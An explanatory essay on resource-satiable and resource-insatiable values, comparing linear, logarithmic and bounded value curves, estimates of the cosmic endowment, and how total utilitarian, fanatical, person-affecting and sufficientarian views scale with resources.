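# Resource-satiable and resource-insatiable values in moral theories and human preferences

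## What it means for a value to be satiable in resources

Some values can be almost completely fulfilled with a small amount of resources. For others, doubling the resources would always double the good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the difference in 2025 with two agents, one that wants as many happy minds as possible to exist and one that wants a good life for itself and its family. A single planet would give the second agent nearly everything it could want, but the first would do twice as well with two planets and a billion times as well with a billion.

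In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagined a world in which machines far more capable than people had multiplied economic output many times over. They observed that such a rich society could "nearly max out" many of the values people hold today by spending a small fraction of its income, and they called these values resource-satiable.

Resources here are the matter, energy, space and time that an agent can use. Studies of people living today use money as a stand-in. A value hypothesis is a candidate account of what is good, such as the claim that only happiness matters, and an agent may be unsure which of several hypotheses is right. Each hypothesis has a resource-to-value function, which gives the most value, as measured by that hypothesis, that anyone could obtain from each amount of resources. A value is satiable if a small fraction of the available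 resources is enough to obtain nearly all the attainable value, and insatiable if the attainable value keeps rising substantially as resources grow.

Because the definition uses the words "the most", the function describes only the best possible use of resources. A civilisation could own a galaxy and do nothing good with it. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that the best uses of resources probably achieve far more per unit than almost any other use, so the gap between what is possible and what happens could be very large. How much is lost through waste depends on how value scales with resources. A civilisation that wastes 99.9% of its stars loses 99.9% of the achievable value if value is linear, but almost nothing if it has billions of stars and the value in question needs only a few.

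### Three curves

The simplest curve relating the value obtained, V, to the amount of resources, R, is a straight line, V = R. A linear value doubles when the resources devoted to it double, however large they already are. Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, is the usual example.

The second curve is logarithmic: V = ln(1 + R/s), where ln is the natural logarithm and s, the saturation scale, is the amount of resources at which the curve bends noticeably. Well beyond s, every doubling of resources adds about 0.69 to V. If s is far below a thousand stars, going from a thousand stars to two thousand is worth about as much as going from a billion to two billion. The curve becomes very flat, but V still grows without limit as resources increase.

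The third curve, V = 1 − e^(−R/s), describes a bounded value, which can approach a ceiling of 1 but never exceed it. The first s units of resources bring the agent 63% of the way to the ceiling, the next s units close 63% of the remaining distance, and so on. Here s is a saturation scale in the full sense, the amount of resources over which a satiable value gains most of what it can gain.

Value could also grow faster than resources, so that a civilisation with twice the stars could do more than twice as much good. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this very implausible. A footnote in *Better Futures*, the Forethought series that includes their essay, gives a reason: someone with such a value would accept a high risk of human extinction for the chance of settling space just slightly faster. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt curves that, like the logarithm, rise ever more slowly but without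 limit. Someone with a logarithmic value would still prefer small chances of enormous gains to guarantees of very large ones, and would have to give up the attractive idea that each region of the universe adds its own separate amount to the total. They think such curves have nearly all the drawbacks of both linear and bounded ones. These are objections to the logarithm as part of a true moral theory. It can still coherently describe what an agent cares about, and economists use it routinely.

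These formulas should exclude curvature that comes from how efficiently resources produce what the agent values. A second tractor adds less to a small farm's output than the first, though the farmer may value each extra tonne of grain as much as the last. Forethought separates such instrumental returns from the value of the end product. Instrumental returns can also increase with scale, since a larger economy gains from specialisation and trade. The linear case assumes that these effects even out at very large scales, where one region of the universe is much like another, so that any remaining curvature comes from what the agent values.

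### Curvature as a claim about gambles

Nothing so far explains what it means for an agent to have one of these curves rather than another. All three rise with R, so three agents, one for each curve, would always choose the larger of two guaranteed amounts of resources, and an observer could not tell them apart from these choices. Saying that a second star is "worth less" than the first is therefore meaningless until something fixes the units of value.

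Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, uses an agent's preferences between gambles to assign numbers to outcomes. A gamble, or prospect, is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Suppose that an agent can compare any two prospects, and that its preferences satisfy transitivity (if A is better than B and B than C, then A is better than C), continuity and independence. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that every outcome can then be given a number so that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher probability-weighted average. Only the zero point and the unit of these numbers are arbitrary.

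This gives a way to measure value, which Forethought applies to whole futures. Extinction has value 0 and the best feasible future has value 1, where "best feasible" means roughly the luckiest one in ten thousand of the ways things could go. The value of any other future is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that future for certain and taking a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. So when Moorhouse and MacAskill call one future more than twice as good as another, they mean that a coin flip between the better future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the other.

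We can test how an agent values resources by applying the recipe to a fair coin flip that doubles the agent's present share R on heads and takes all of it on tails. If value is linear in resources, the flip is worth ½ × 2R + ½ × 0 = R, which is what the agent already has, so it is indifferent. If value instead follows the bounded curve and the agent holds an amount s, its share is worth 0.63 and twice that share would be worth 0.86. The flip is then worth only 0.43, so the agent refuses.

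An agent with the bounded curve breaks even on the gamble when its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−R/s)). If it holds a hundredth of s, it needs a 50.2% chance, almost the same as a linear agent. At s it needs 73%, and at five times s it needs 99.3%. The logarithmic agent needs only 63% at s, but 97% once it holds a hundred billion times s. Whether an agent refuses therefore depends on how much it already has, and a poor agent with a satiable value may gamble almost as freely as a linear one.

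Bostrom and colleagues apply this reasoning to ordinary people. They suggest that most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none. The expected number of lives is one in both cases, so a person who valued power linearly would be indifferent. If most people do have this preference, the value of power levels off quickly for them. Bostrom and colleagues offer the claim as a plausible generalisation, though, and report no survey.

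Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a common-sense utopia, a society of a hundred billion people at any time, wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like, which stays within roughly one solar system. They compare a guarantee of this society with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. For anyone whose value is linear in resources, the 0.001% chance is far better, because a near-best future would fill billions of galaxies. With the bounded curve and a saturation scale of one star, the guarantee is worth 0.63, so the agent would want at least a 63% chance of the near-best future before giving it up.

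The method may not work for moral views on which some outcomes cannot be compared, because no such curve need exist for them. It also cannot distinguish an agent that cares less about the second star from one that cares equally about both but dislikes risk for its own sake. Both turn down the coin flip, so expected utility theory describes both with the same bent curve. Anyone who thinks these are different states of mind will want evidence beyond gambles before calling a value satiable.

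### The size of the cosmic endowment

Whether a small fraction of the available resources is enough depends on the total available. For an individual, the total might be a lifetime's income. For humanity, the upper limit is the cosmic endowment, which is all the resources that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach.

The limit exists because space is expanding at an accelerating rate. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, considers a ray of light that leaves Earth today. As the galaxies ahead of it move further apart, its progress from one to the next slows towards a halt. The furthest galaxy it can ever approach is now 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls the sphere within that distance the affectable universe. It contains less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can currently observe, and it shrinks over time. These figures come from the most widely accepted cosmological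 model, whose parameters astronomers have measured to about 1%. Ord warns that the model is not settled, and if the expansion turned out not to accelerate, the limits might not apply.

Estimates of the number of reachable stars vary by a factor of up to ten thousand. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe, and *No easy eutopia* gives a total of 10^22 stars, or about 500 billion per galaxy. Bostrom and colleagues give 10^18 to 10^20 reachable stars. Arbital's online reference entry *Cosmic endowment* gives about 4 × 10^20.

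The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The affectable universe is the region that light could reach, while the smaller figures count the stars that spacecraft could reach. Bostrom and colleagues consider self-replicating probes that travel at "some meaningful fraction" of the speed of light, and probes that get half as far as light cover only an eighth of the volume. Speed alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because reducing 10^22 stars to 10^18 would require the probes to get only about one twenty-second as far as light. Differences in the assumed number of stars in an average galaxy probably matter as well.

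Bostrom and colleagues also assume that no other intelligent civilisation exists in the observable universe. Any others that sent out probes would leave less for a civilisation from Earth. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that these stars could support something like 10^35 biological human lives, or 10^58 or more if minds can run on computers. For someone who cares about the number of lives, whether minds can run on computers is therefore a larger uncertainty than the number of stars.

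### The same value under different endowments

With the largest estimate, 10^22 stars, and a saturation scale of one star (about the size of the common-sense utopia), the three curves differ enormously in how many stars an agent needs to reach a given share of the value it could attain.

| Share of attainable value | Linear | Logarithmic | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 × 10^21 stars | 10^11 stars | 0.7 stars |
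| 90% | 9 × 10^21 stars | 6 × 10^19 stars | 2.3 stars |
| 99% | 9.9 × 10^21 stars | 6 × 10^21 stars | 4.6 stars |

The bounded value reaches 99% of its maximum with about five stars, and all the other stars in the affectable universe add only the last 1%. The linear value reaches half of its maximum only with half of the stars.

A logarithmic value is harder to classify. It has no upper bound, yet an agent reaches half of the attainable value with 10^11 stars, which is fewer than an average galaxy holds on these figures and one hundred-billionth of the endowment. Reaching 90% takes about 6 × 10^19 stars, or 0.6% of the total, but reaching 99% takes 60% of all the stars. Whether a logarithmic value counts as satiable therefore depends on how strictly one reads "nearly everything". It is plainly satiable if 90% is enough, but at 99% it behaves much more like the linear value. A value can also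 be satiable in practice without being bounded in principle, which is a reason to distinguish the two terms.

If the endowment is only 10^18 stars, the figures for the bounded value are effectively unchanged. The logarithmic agent needs a billion stars for half of its attainable value and 1.6% of the endowment for 90%. The linear agent loses 99.99% of the value it could otherwise have attained. So the disagreement between the estimates in the previous section matters greatly to someone with a linear value and hardly at all to someone whose value levels off within a few stars.

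The saturation scale, s, matters as much as the shape of the curve. Suppose that an agent's value is bounded but that s is a whole galaxy. Before the 1920s, an astronomer might have told this agent that the Milky Way was the whole universe. Over that range the agent's curve would have been only slightly bent, and it would have needed 38% of the stars to get half of the attainable value, compared with 50% for a linear agent. Around that time, as Moorhouse and MacAskill note, cosmologists began to realise that the affectable universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. With 20 billion galaxies in reach, the agent gets 99% of its maximum value from fewer than five. Its values are now satiable rather than nearly linear only because more resources are available.

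The same effect makes satiability hard to detect at small scales. Humanity today captures a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, so doubling our resources would almost double any value whose saturation scale is one star. The difference between such a value and a linear one would become noticeable only with far more resources.

### What satiability is not

Satisficing is a rule of choice on which an agent looks for an option that is good enough and then stops looking. The rule is independent of the shape of the agent's value. A satisficer with a linear value might settle for five stars even though a thousand would be two hundred times as good by its own standards. A maximiser with the bounded value and five stars would take a sixth if it could do so without risk or sacrifice, because the sixth would raise the value from 0.993 to 0.998. Similarly, an AI system with satiable goals would have little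 reason to run risks for more resources but might still take whatever it could get without risk or sacrifice.

A satiable value can still require a great deal of resources. One example is guaranteeing every person on Earth an income of $40,000 a year, along with excellent healthcare and entertainment. For 7.6 billion people, the income alone comes to about $304 trillion a year, nearly four times the world's output of $81 trillion in 2017. But the sum is finite, and Bostrom and colleagues, who give this example, calculate that it would take 5% of world output once the economy had grown 50 to 75 times, or about six doublings. An agent with the much humbler goal of writing out as many digits of π as possible is insatiable, because it could use every star in the sky to write more.

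People also confuse how much an agent cares about something with how quickly its concern levels off. Bostrom and colleagues describe a planner who cares mostly about what consumers want and only a little about the welfare of farm animals. In a poor economy, she permits factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. In a sufficiently rich one, even a slight concern for the animals is enough for her to end it, because the cost is trivial next to everything else she can afford. A weak concern is a curve multiplied by a small number, which lowers the curve everywhere but doesn't change the level of resources at which it flattens.

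The smooth curves above can level off only if returns diminish, but diminishing returns don't guarantee that they will. If value grows with the square root of resources, each extra star is worth less than the one before, and an agent with this value refuses double or nothing at even odds because it needs a 71% chance of winning. Yet however large the endowment is, the agent needs a quarter of it for half of the attainable value and 81% for nine tenths, so a small fraction is never close to enough. Refusing a single coin flip therefore shows that returns diminish, but doesn't show whether the value is satiable. A better sign of satiability is that the agent demands ever safer odds as it gets richer, until it will hardly risk its share at all.

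The philosopher Joseph Raz drew a similar line decades earlier, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). According to Edward (2022), in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?*, Raz defines a satiable principle as one that an agent can meet completely, and an insatiable principle as one that an agent can always satisfy to a higher degree. Raz's example is close to Bostrom's pair of agents. He thought that the principle that one should make people happy is satiable and the principle that one should maximise pleasure is insatiable, and he criticised utilitarians for reading the first as if it were the second. He also separately described some principles as diminishing, meaning that their claims on us weaken as we do more to meet them. In his view, the ideals at the foundation of morality and politics are all "diminishing and satiable".

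Raz's test is stricter than a test of satiability in resources needs to be. By his definition, neither the logarithm nor the bounded curve is satiable, because an agent with either value could always do a little better. His test also does not depend on an endowment, so a principle that would take a million galaxies to fulfil is satiable if it can be completely fulfilled.

Edward doubts that Raz can maintain his thesis. He argues that the obvious reason to think fundamental principles are satiable is that we ought to do only what we can do. But in a later paper Raz discussed a lifeguard who cannot save both the three people drowning on one side and the two on the other. Raz held that there is reason to save all five, and that the lifeguard should go to the three because this comes closer to complete compliance. Edward concludes that if there can be reason to do what nobody is able to do, Raz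 cannot rule out insatiable fundamental moral principles.

The objection seems to undercut an argument from "ought implies can", but it does not show that Raz contradicts himself. A demand can have a point at which it would be fully met even if someone is unable to reach it. Five rescues would complete the lifeguard's task, and although a lone lifeguard lacks the resources for them, a second lifeguard might make them possible. The case also separates Raz's two categories, because the demand is satiable but does not diminish. Each of the five lives counts equally, and there is no sixth person to save.

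## Why total utilitarianism scales with resources

The total view, which ranks outcomes by total welfare, is the part of total utilitarianism that determines how value grows with resources. In *Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen writes it as V = u1 + u2 + … + un, where n is the number of people who ever live and each u is one person's lifetime welfare.

This formula contains three moral premises but does not include resources. Concluding that value is linear in resources also requires an empirical premise about what resources can do.

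### The four premises

The formula implies that adding a happy person improves the world by exactly that person's welfare. Defenders of person-affecting views disagree, because they think outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. So do those who accept what Mogensen calls the Axiological Asymmetry, the view that an extra life of suffering makes the world worse but an extra life worth living makes it neither better nor worse. Mogensen also mentions the view that populations of different sizes are incomparable, but he doubts that it is even minimally plausible, since it implies that a billion blissful lives are no better than a billion and one lives of pure suffering.

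The total view values the millionth happy life as much as the first. On the average view, an extra person exactly as happy as everyone else adds no value, so 100 trillion people at some level of welfare are only as good as 100 billion at the same level. Variable-value views combine total and average welfare. Linearity requires value to be proportional to total welfare, not just to increase with it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, 2026) describes a bounded total utilitarianism, on which value always rises with total welfare but never passes a ceiling.

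Where and when people live makes no difference to the total. Someone who discounts future welfare rejects this, and even a low discount rate means that value no longer grows linearly with resources. At 0.1% a year, a life 100,000 years from now, roughly the time light takes to cross the Milky Way, counts for less than 10^-43 of a life today. The volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, while the weight given to welfare there shrinks exponentially. Almost all the discounted value therefore comes from stars within about 10,000 light years.

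The empirical premise is that each additional life requires the same amount of resources, so twice as many stars can support twice as many people equally well. An economist might dispute this, because on a crowded planet each extra person leaves less land for the others. The premise becomes plausible when a population grows by settling new stars similar to those it has already settled.

### Fixed and variable populations

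People usually benefit less from each extra unit of resources as they become richer. Total welfare therefore tends to grow more slowly than resources when the number of people is fixed, but it can grow in proportion to resources if they are used to support more people.

Let each person's welfare be ln(c/c0), where c is what the person consumes over a lifetime and c0 is the consumption at which a life is neutral, neither good nor bad for the person living it. Because returns diminish, a totalist who has R units of resources and n people to support does best by sharing equally. Each person then consumes R/n, and total welfare is

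V = n · ln(R/(n·c0)).

If n is fixed, this is a logarithmic function of R, which flattens as the population gets richer.

Now suppose the totalist can also choose n. An extra person adds a new life's welfare but leaves a smaller share for everyone else. The derivative of V with respect to n is ln(R/(n·c0)) − 1, which is positive when each person's welfare is above 1 and negative when it is below 1. Total welfare is therefore highest when each person has a welfare of 1 and consumes e·c0, about 2.7 times the neutral level. The population is then R/(e·c0), and since each person contributes 1, total welfare is also R/(e·c0), which is linear in R.

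| Resources, in units of c0 | Total welfare with 100 people | Total welfare with the best number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 230 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 461 | 3,679 |
| 100,000 | 691 | 36,788 |
| 1,000,000 | 921 | 367,879 |

When resources increase a thousandfold, total welfare becomes four times as large for the fixed population and a thousand times as large for the variable population. The total view is insatiable even though each additional resource benefits a person less than the one before, because a totalist uses the extra resources to add new people, who benefit most from the first resources they receive.

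This result does not depend on the logarithm. Suppose a totalist has found the best possible use of R. With 2R, they could create a second copy of the same population, so 2R is worth at least twice as much as R. It cannot be worth more than twice as much, because then half of the best population for 2R would be a better use of R than the supposed best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar point about any view on which each parcel of resources adds value independently. On such a view, some arrangement of matter must produce value most efficiently, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. The arrangement might be a planet that flourishes for an entire epoch, or a computer the size of a sugar cube that runs a short experience of bliss.

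The people in the best population are not especially well off. In the last row of the table, 100 people could each have a welfare of 9.2, but the totalist prefers 367,879 people with a welfare of 1 each. If new technology halves the neutral level, c0, every star becomes worth twice as much, which is why the possibility of running minds on computers has such a large effect on estimates of what the future could contain.

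### Astronomical waste

If value is linear in resources, leaving stars unused loses value. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster alone, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed it has about 10^13 stars, that a civilisation could extract 10^42 computer operations per second from each, and that a human brain performs about 10^17 operations per second or fewer. On these figures, each star could run 10^25 minds at once and the supercluster could run 10^38. Every century of delay in settling it therefore loses about 10^38 potential lives, or 10^29 per second. In case computers cannot run minds, Bostrom also made an estimate with ten billion biological humans around each star, which still gives a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

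Bostrom argues that safety matters far more to a utilitarian than speed, even though these numbers seem to imply that a utilitarian should speed up technology by any means available. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people today could cause or prevent would last for years or decades. If a settled supercluster would flourish for a billion years, then raising the probability that it gets settled by one percentage point is worth as much as ten million years of its existence. Total utilitarians should therefore make it "priority number one, two, three and four" to reduce existential risk, the risk that something wipes out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limits what it can achieve.

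Someone who sees little added value in resources beyond a few stars could also care a great deal about extinction, because it would destroy nearly everything they value. But Bostrom's figures for unused stars would hardly matter to them.

The argument holds even if humanity never leaves Earth, because time is a resource too. Mogensen considers a future in which a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, which comes to about 10^16 lives. In 2013, Bostrom calculated that with this many lives at stake, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a hundred million people.

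Forethought accepts that the stakes are this high but rejects the exclusive focus on existential risk. Suppose that a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but would also make the future permanently 5% less valuable by entrenching authoritarian control. Without the government, the expected value is 99% of what the future could have been, compared with 95% with it. A totalist should therefore reject the world government even though it minimises extinction risk. The objection seems arithmetically correct, and it doesn't change the estimate of the stakes.

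### Other linear values

Bostrom observes that the argument for regretting unsettled space also applies to non-utilitarians who care about noble character, meaningful relationships, individual expression or the appreciation of beauty, as long as each instance counts fully however many others there are. The conclusion still holds if part of what someone values is diversity, which may become harder to add to as the population grows, provided that some other significant part grows linearly with population.

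A critical-level view is a close relative of the total view on which a life adds value only to the extent that its welfare exceeds some positive level k. In the model of consumption and welfare, the best population on this view has fewer and happier people than on the total view. Each person has a welfare of 1 + k, and the total value is R/(e^(1+k)·c0). With k = 2, each unit of resources produces only 14% as much value as on the total view, but doubling the resources still doubles the value.

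Total prioritarians give extra weight to people who are badly off by applying a concave function to each person's welfare before summing. If the function is the square root, they prefer a larger population than a total utilitarian would, with each person's welfare at only 0.5. Total value is again linear in resources, because the concave function applies to each life separately and the number of lives has no limit.

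Mogensen uses the Axiological Asymmetry to show that disvalue can grow linearly with the number of miserable lives even when happy lives add no value. Derek Parfit held that an extra life of extreme agony is just as bad however many similar lives there are. Infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which kills children after lives that may not be worth living, affects about one newborn in 320,000 in the United States. At that rate, a future of 10^16 people would include more than 30 billion cases. The possible harm grows in proportion to the size of the future, but extra resources cannot add any good. On the asymmetric view, the best possible outcome is a universe with no miserable lives, whether its galaxies are empty or thriving.

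Linear aims do not have to be moral or even sensible. Forethought mentions people who might build endless temples to their favoured god, want to live as long as possible, or collect cosmic resources as others collect stamps. Each additional temple or resource counts as much as the last, so someone with these aims could use every star, just as a total utilitarian could. A civilisation might therefore use the whole cosmic endowment without producing much that a total utilitarian would value.

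### Common-sense utopia as a test

Anyone whose values are linear in resources would trade a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.001% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. This is one of the hardest cases for such views. With 10^22 stars in reach, the gamble is worth 10^17 times as much as the guarantee, even if common-sense utopia makes the best possible use of its one star. A total utilitarian would give up the guarantee for any chance better than 1 in 10^22, and so would accept near-certain extinction.

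The gap is even larger if minds can run on computers. On Bostrom's figures, a single star could power 10^25 such minds, a hundred trillion times the population of common-sense utopia. If they could be as happy as the people in that utopia, a total utilitarian would conclude that the utopia wastes almost all the potential value of even its own star.

Most people would probably find these conclusions unacceptable. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports its authors' common-sense intuition that no possible future is good enough to justify giving up common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. This intuition is strong evidence that people do not value the size of the future linearly. It is weaker evidence about what is actually good, because at least two things could distort it.

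Much of the intuition against the gamble may come from concern for everyone now alive, since the gamble almost certainly ends their lives, although on the total view their deaths are a tiny part of what is at stake. The intuition might weaken if nobody existed yet and the choice were only about which population to create. It may also arise because nobody can picture the difference between a hundred billion people and 10^33. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people could live happily in a society that is far too small and never notice anything wrong, since a larger one would not make any of them better off. But someone who still finds the gamble unacceptable after considering both explanations has a good reason to reject at least one of the premises.

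### The charge of fanaticism

Philosophers call a view fanatical if it favours tiny chances of enormous value over any modest certainty. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, illustrates this with a choice between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One would certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other would use the money to research computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may become common in the far future. The donation has a tiny chance of making the research succeed where it would otherwise fail, which would allow infinitely many blissful lives. Even if that chance is 1 in 10^100, the research has the higher expected value. The same holds for a finite number of lives if the number is large enough.

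This result follows from assuming that value grows without limit as lives are added and that a gamble is worth its probability-weighted average value. A totalist could avoid it by rejecting the second assumption while still ranking outcomes by total value. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that this also has implausible consequences.

In one thought experiment, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999 squared, and keeps going, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every exchange looks like an excellent deal. But after 50,000 of them, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and almost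 certainly dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas consider all three possible responses unpalatable. An agent can be reckless and accept every deal, or timid and refuse one of them, giving up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The third response is to deny transitivity, so that each ticket can be better than the one before it without the last being better than the first. A total utilitarian who maximises expected value is reckless. Someone with the bounded curve and a saturation scale of 1,000 years is timid. They would accept the exchanges up to 10,000 years and then refuse 100,000, because 10,000 years already provides 99.995% of the attainable value, and the extra 0.1% risk would reduce expected value by more than the additional years would increase it.

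Timidity leads to odd judgements even when no probability is small. Suppose ten billion years of happy life are very close to the upper limit of value. One coin flip offers these ten billion years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another offers 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a timid agent could prefer the first coin flip, because for that agent the extra second of misery outweighs all the additional happy years.

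Ordinary risk aversion does not prevent recklessness, since even an agent with logarithmic utility will accept any tiny probability if the prize is large enough. The agent could instead ignore every probability below some threshold, but then a chance of creating 10^80 lives just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one life just above it.

Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is the most plausible option. He argues that intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. He also argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their ranking of gambles depend on remote events that nobody can affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Russell and Goodsell have since criticised this argument, and Wilkinson defends its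 premises in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

The evidence about jurors shows that people handle small probabilities badly, but not which way they err when the prize is enormous. The case for fanaticism therefore depends mainly on the problems with the alternatives, and an agent can avoid those problems without becoming a fanatic. According to an online summary of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney argues only that people should not be committed to rejecting fanatical gambles. He thinks sceptics should favour incomplete preferences, which do not settle the matter either way.

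### Impossibility results for unbounded value

Other objections concern gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4 units, a 1/8 chance of 8 units, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, even though every possible prize is finite. An agent whose values are linear therefore prefers the gamble to any prize it could yield. If the agent holds one such gamble and learns the result, it will always want to trade the prize for a new gamble of the same kind, even though the two gambles were equally good at the start.

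Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless view has a version of this problem, whether or not the agent maximises expected value. The agent must give up one of two principles. One is that a gamble is better than another if it is better than each of the other's possible outcomes. The other is that a gamble is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well no matter what happens. Russell and Isaacs (2020) show in *Infinite Prospects* that people with St Petersburg preferences also violate versions of the standard axioms of expected utility theory that cover infinitely many possibilities. Timid agents with bounded values avoid these problems.

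These results are a serious objection to unbounded value as a complete theory of choice, but they do not rule out linear value in every situation. A commenter on the LessWrong post *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* argues that the trouble arises only when extremely good or bad outcomes are likely enough that the averages are not finite. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, find that if there may be infinitely many people, many theories besides utilitarianism also face a conflict between two principles: that what is better for everyone is better overall, and that what is sure to turn out better is better.

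A finite cosmic endowment would remove the infinities and limit the gambles a total utilitarian has to accept. If the endowment can support 10^58 lives of a century each, the devil in Beckstead and Thomas's story runs out of years to offer after 60 exchanges, when the ticket still has a 94% chance of working. He could still get a total utilitarian to accept very long odds by demanding a larger cut in probability at each exchange. If he halved the chance each time, the final ticket would have about a 1 in 10^18 chance of working.

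The limit also applies only if the total utilitarian is certain of it. The positronium charity depends on a small probability that physics allows far more life than standard estimates suggest, and nobody can responsibly set that probability at zero.

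## Moral theories that level off, and four ways they do so

On the total view, value keeps growing because extra resources can always support another person, whose welfare counts in full. A moral theory can stop this growth by counting only certain people, by capping what each person can claim, by giving later lives less weight than earlier ones, or by giving little weight to lives that resemble each other. Philosophers have defended all four restrictions, usually for reasons unrelated to the size of the universe. Some of these restrictions allow value to grow more than one might expect.

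### Few claimants

On person-affecting views, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and a child who is never conceived loses nothing. On some views in population ethics, human extinction is therefore neutral apart from its effects on people living today, as Schmidt and Barrett (2023) note in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*.

Almost nobody born in the distant future counts as someone who will exist anyway, because any act with large effects changes which sperm fertilises which egg, and so which people are born. In a footnote to *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom concludes that our choices typically don't make any future people better or worse off, except those who are already fetuses or fertilised eggs. The claimants are then the roughly eight billion people alive now and any animals that count. Carl Shulman's blog post *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) quotes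 the philosopher Michael Plant, who uses this reasoning to favour short-run benefits to existing long-lived creatures, such as humans and dogs but not chickens or ants.

Person-affecting utilitarianism is satiable if the claimants live for ordinary spans, because common-sense utopia would have room for twelve times as many people. Extinction would still be a disaster on this view. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that it would take an average of 40 years of life from each of six billion people, a loss he thought comparable in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease. A person-affecting utilitarian would treat extinction risk as one very important problem among several.

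Bostrom then considers what happens if some people alive today survive long enough to use the stars' resources. He argues that technological forecasts are so unreliable that nobody should put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below about 1%. Those who survive might live for billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds, so even a 1% chance could make the expected benefit astronomical.

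This would make a person-affecting utilitarian care about speed as well as safety. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of those alive, and each would miss the enormous benefit. A one-year delay is therefore about as bad as an extra 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk. To reduce the risk by one percentage point, a person-affecting utilitarian would accept a delay of about sixteen months, whereas Bostrom's total utilitarian would accept more than ten million years.

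The size of the benefit depends on how welfare grows with lifespan. If lifetime welfare is proportional to years lived, a life of a billion years is worth 12.5 million lives of 80 years, and a 1% chance of one is worth 125,000. If welfare instead grows as ln(1 + T/80), where T is the number of years lived, the billion-year life is worth only 24 ordinary lives, and the 1% chance is worth a quarter of one. If welfare follows a bounded curve with a saturation scale of 1,000 years, the billion-year life is worth 13 ordinary lives, and the 1% chance is worth an eighth of one. A person-affecting view is insatiable if welfare is proportional to lifespan, since each of the eight billion people could always use more stars to live longer. On the bounded curve, 5,000 years each would provide 99% of the attainable value, and a single solar system could support that.

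Bostrom observes that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of much more modest means, which suggests that money soon stops helping. But advanced technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and Bostrom sees no clear reason why their benefits must decline sharply. The comparison with Gates is weak evidence about those benefits, because money cannot yet buy a thousand years of healthy life.

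Shulman adds two ways the number of claimants could grow, the first of which involves distant aliens. Our influence spreads no faster than light, so the beings it eventually reaches will exist whatever we do now. If they live for centuries or longer, a civilisation from Earth could follow first contact with help while they were still alive. After billions of years of expansion, hundreds of billions of stars might at any time be within a century of first contact. A person-affecting utilitarian would then want a flourishing civilisation on Earth to help these aliens, although Shulman expects the stakes to be lower than on views that also count contingent people.

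The second involves fission, in which one mind continues as two, for instance through copying onto computers. Some philosophers hold that both resulting people existed all along and shared a single body until the split. If so, existing people could multiply into a population of any size without adding anyone new, and the usual arguments for linear value would apply again. Others hold that fission is death, in which case it changes little. Defenders of person-affecting views can avoid the return to linear value by treating fission as death, but they have no similar way to exclude the aliens.

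### Enough for each person

Sufficientarians hold that morality requires each person to have enough. In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), Harry Frankfurt argued that if everyone had enough, it would not matter morally whether some had more than others. He imagined ten people who each need five units of a resource to survive but have only forty units among them. All ten would die if each got four, but an unequal division could save eight. On his account, a person has enough money when it is reasonable for them to be content with no more.

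Roger Crisp based the threshold on compassion in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003). Below it, people who are worse off have a stronger claim to help, but above it nobody has priority. For example, compassion has no bearing on whether to give fine wine to the rich or the super-rich. Crisp's intuition was that about eighty years of high-quality life is enough for anyone, so nobody would have a special claim to the billion-year lives that Bostrom describes.

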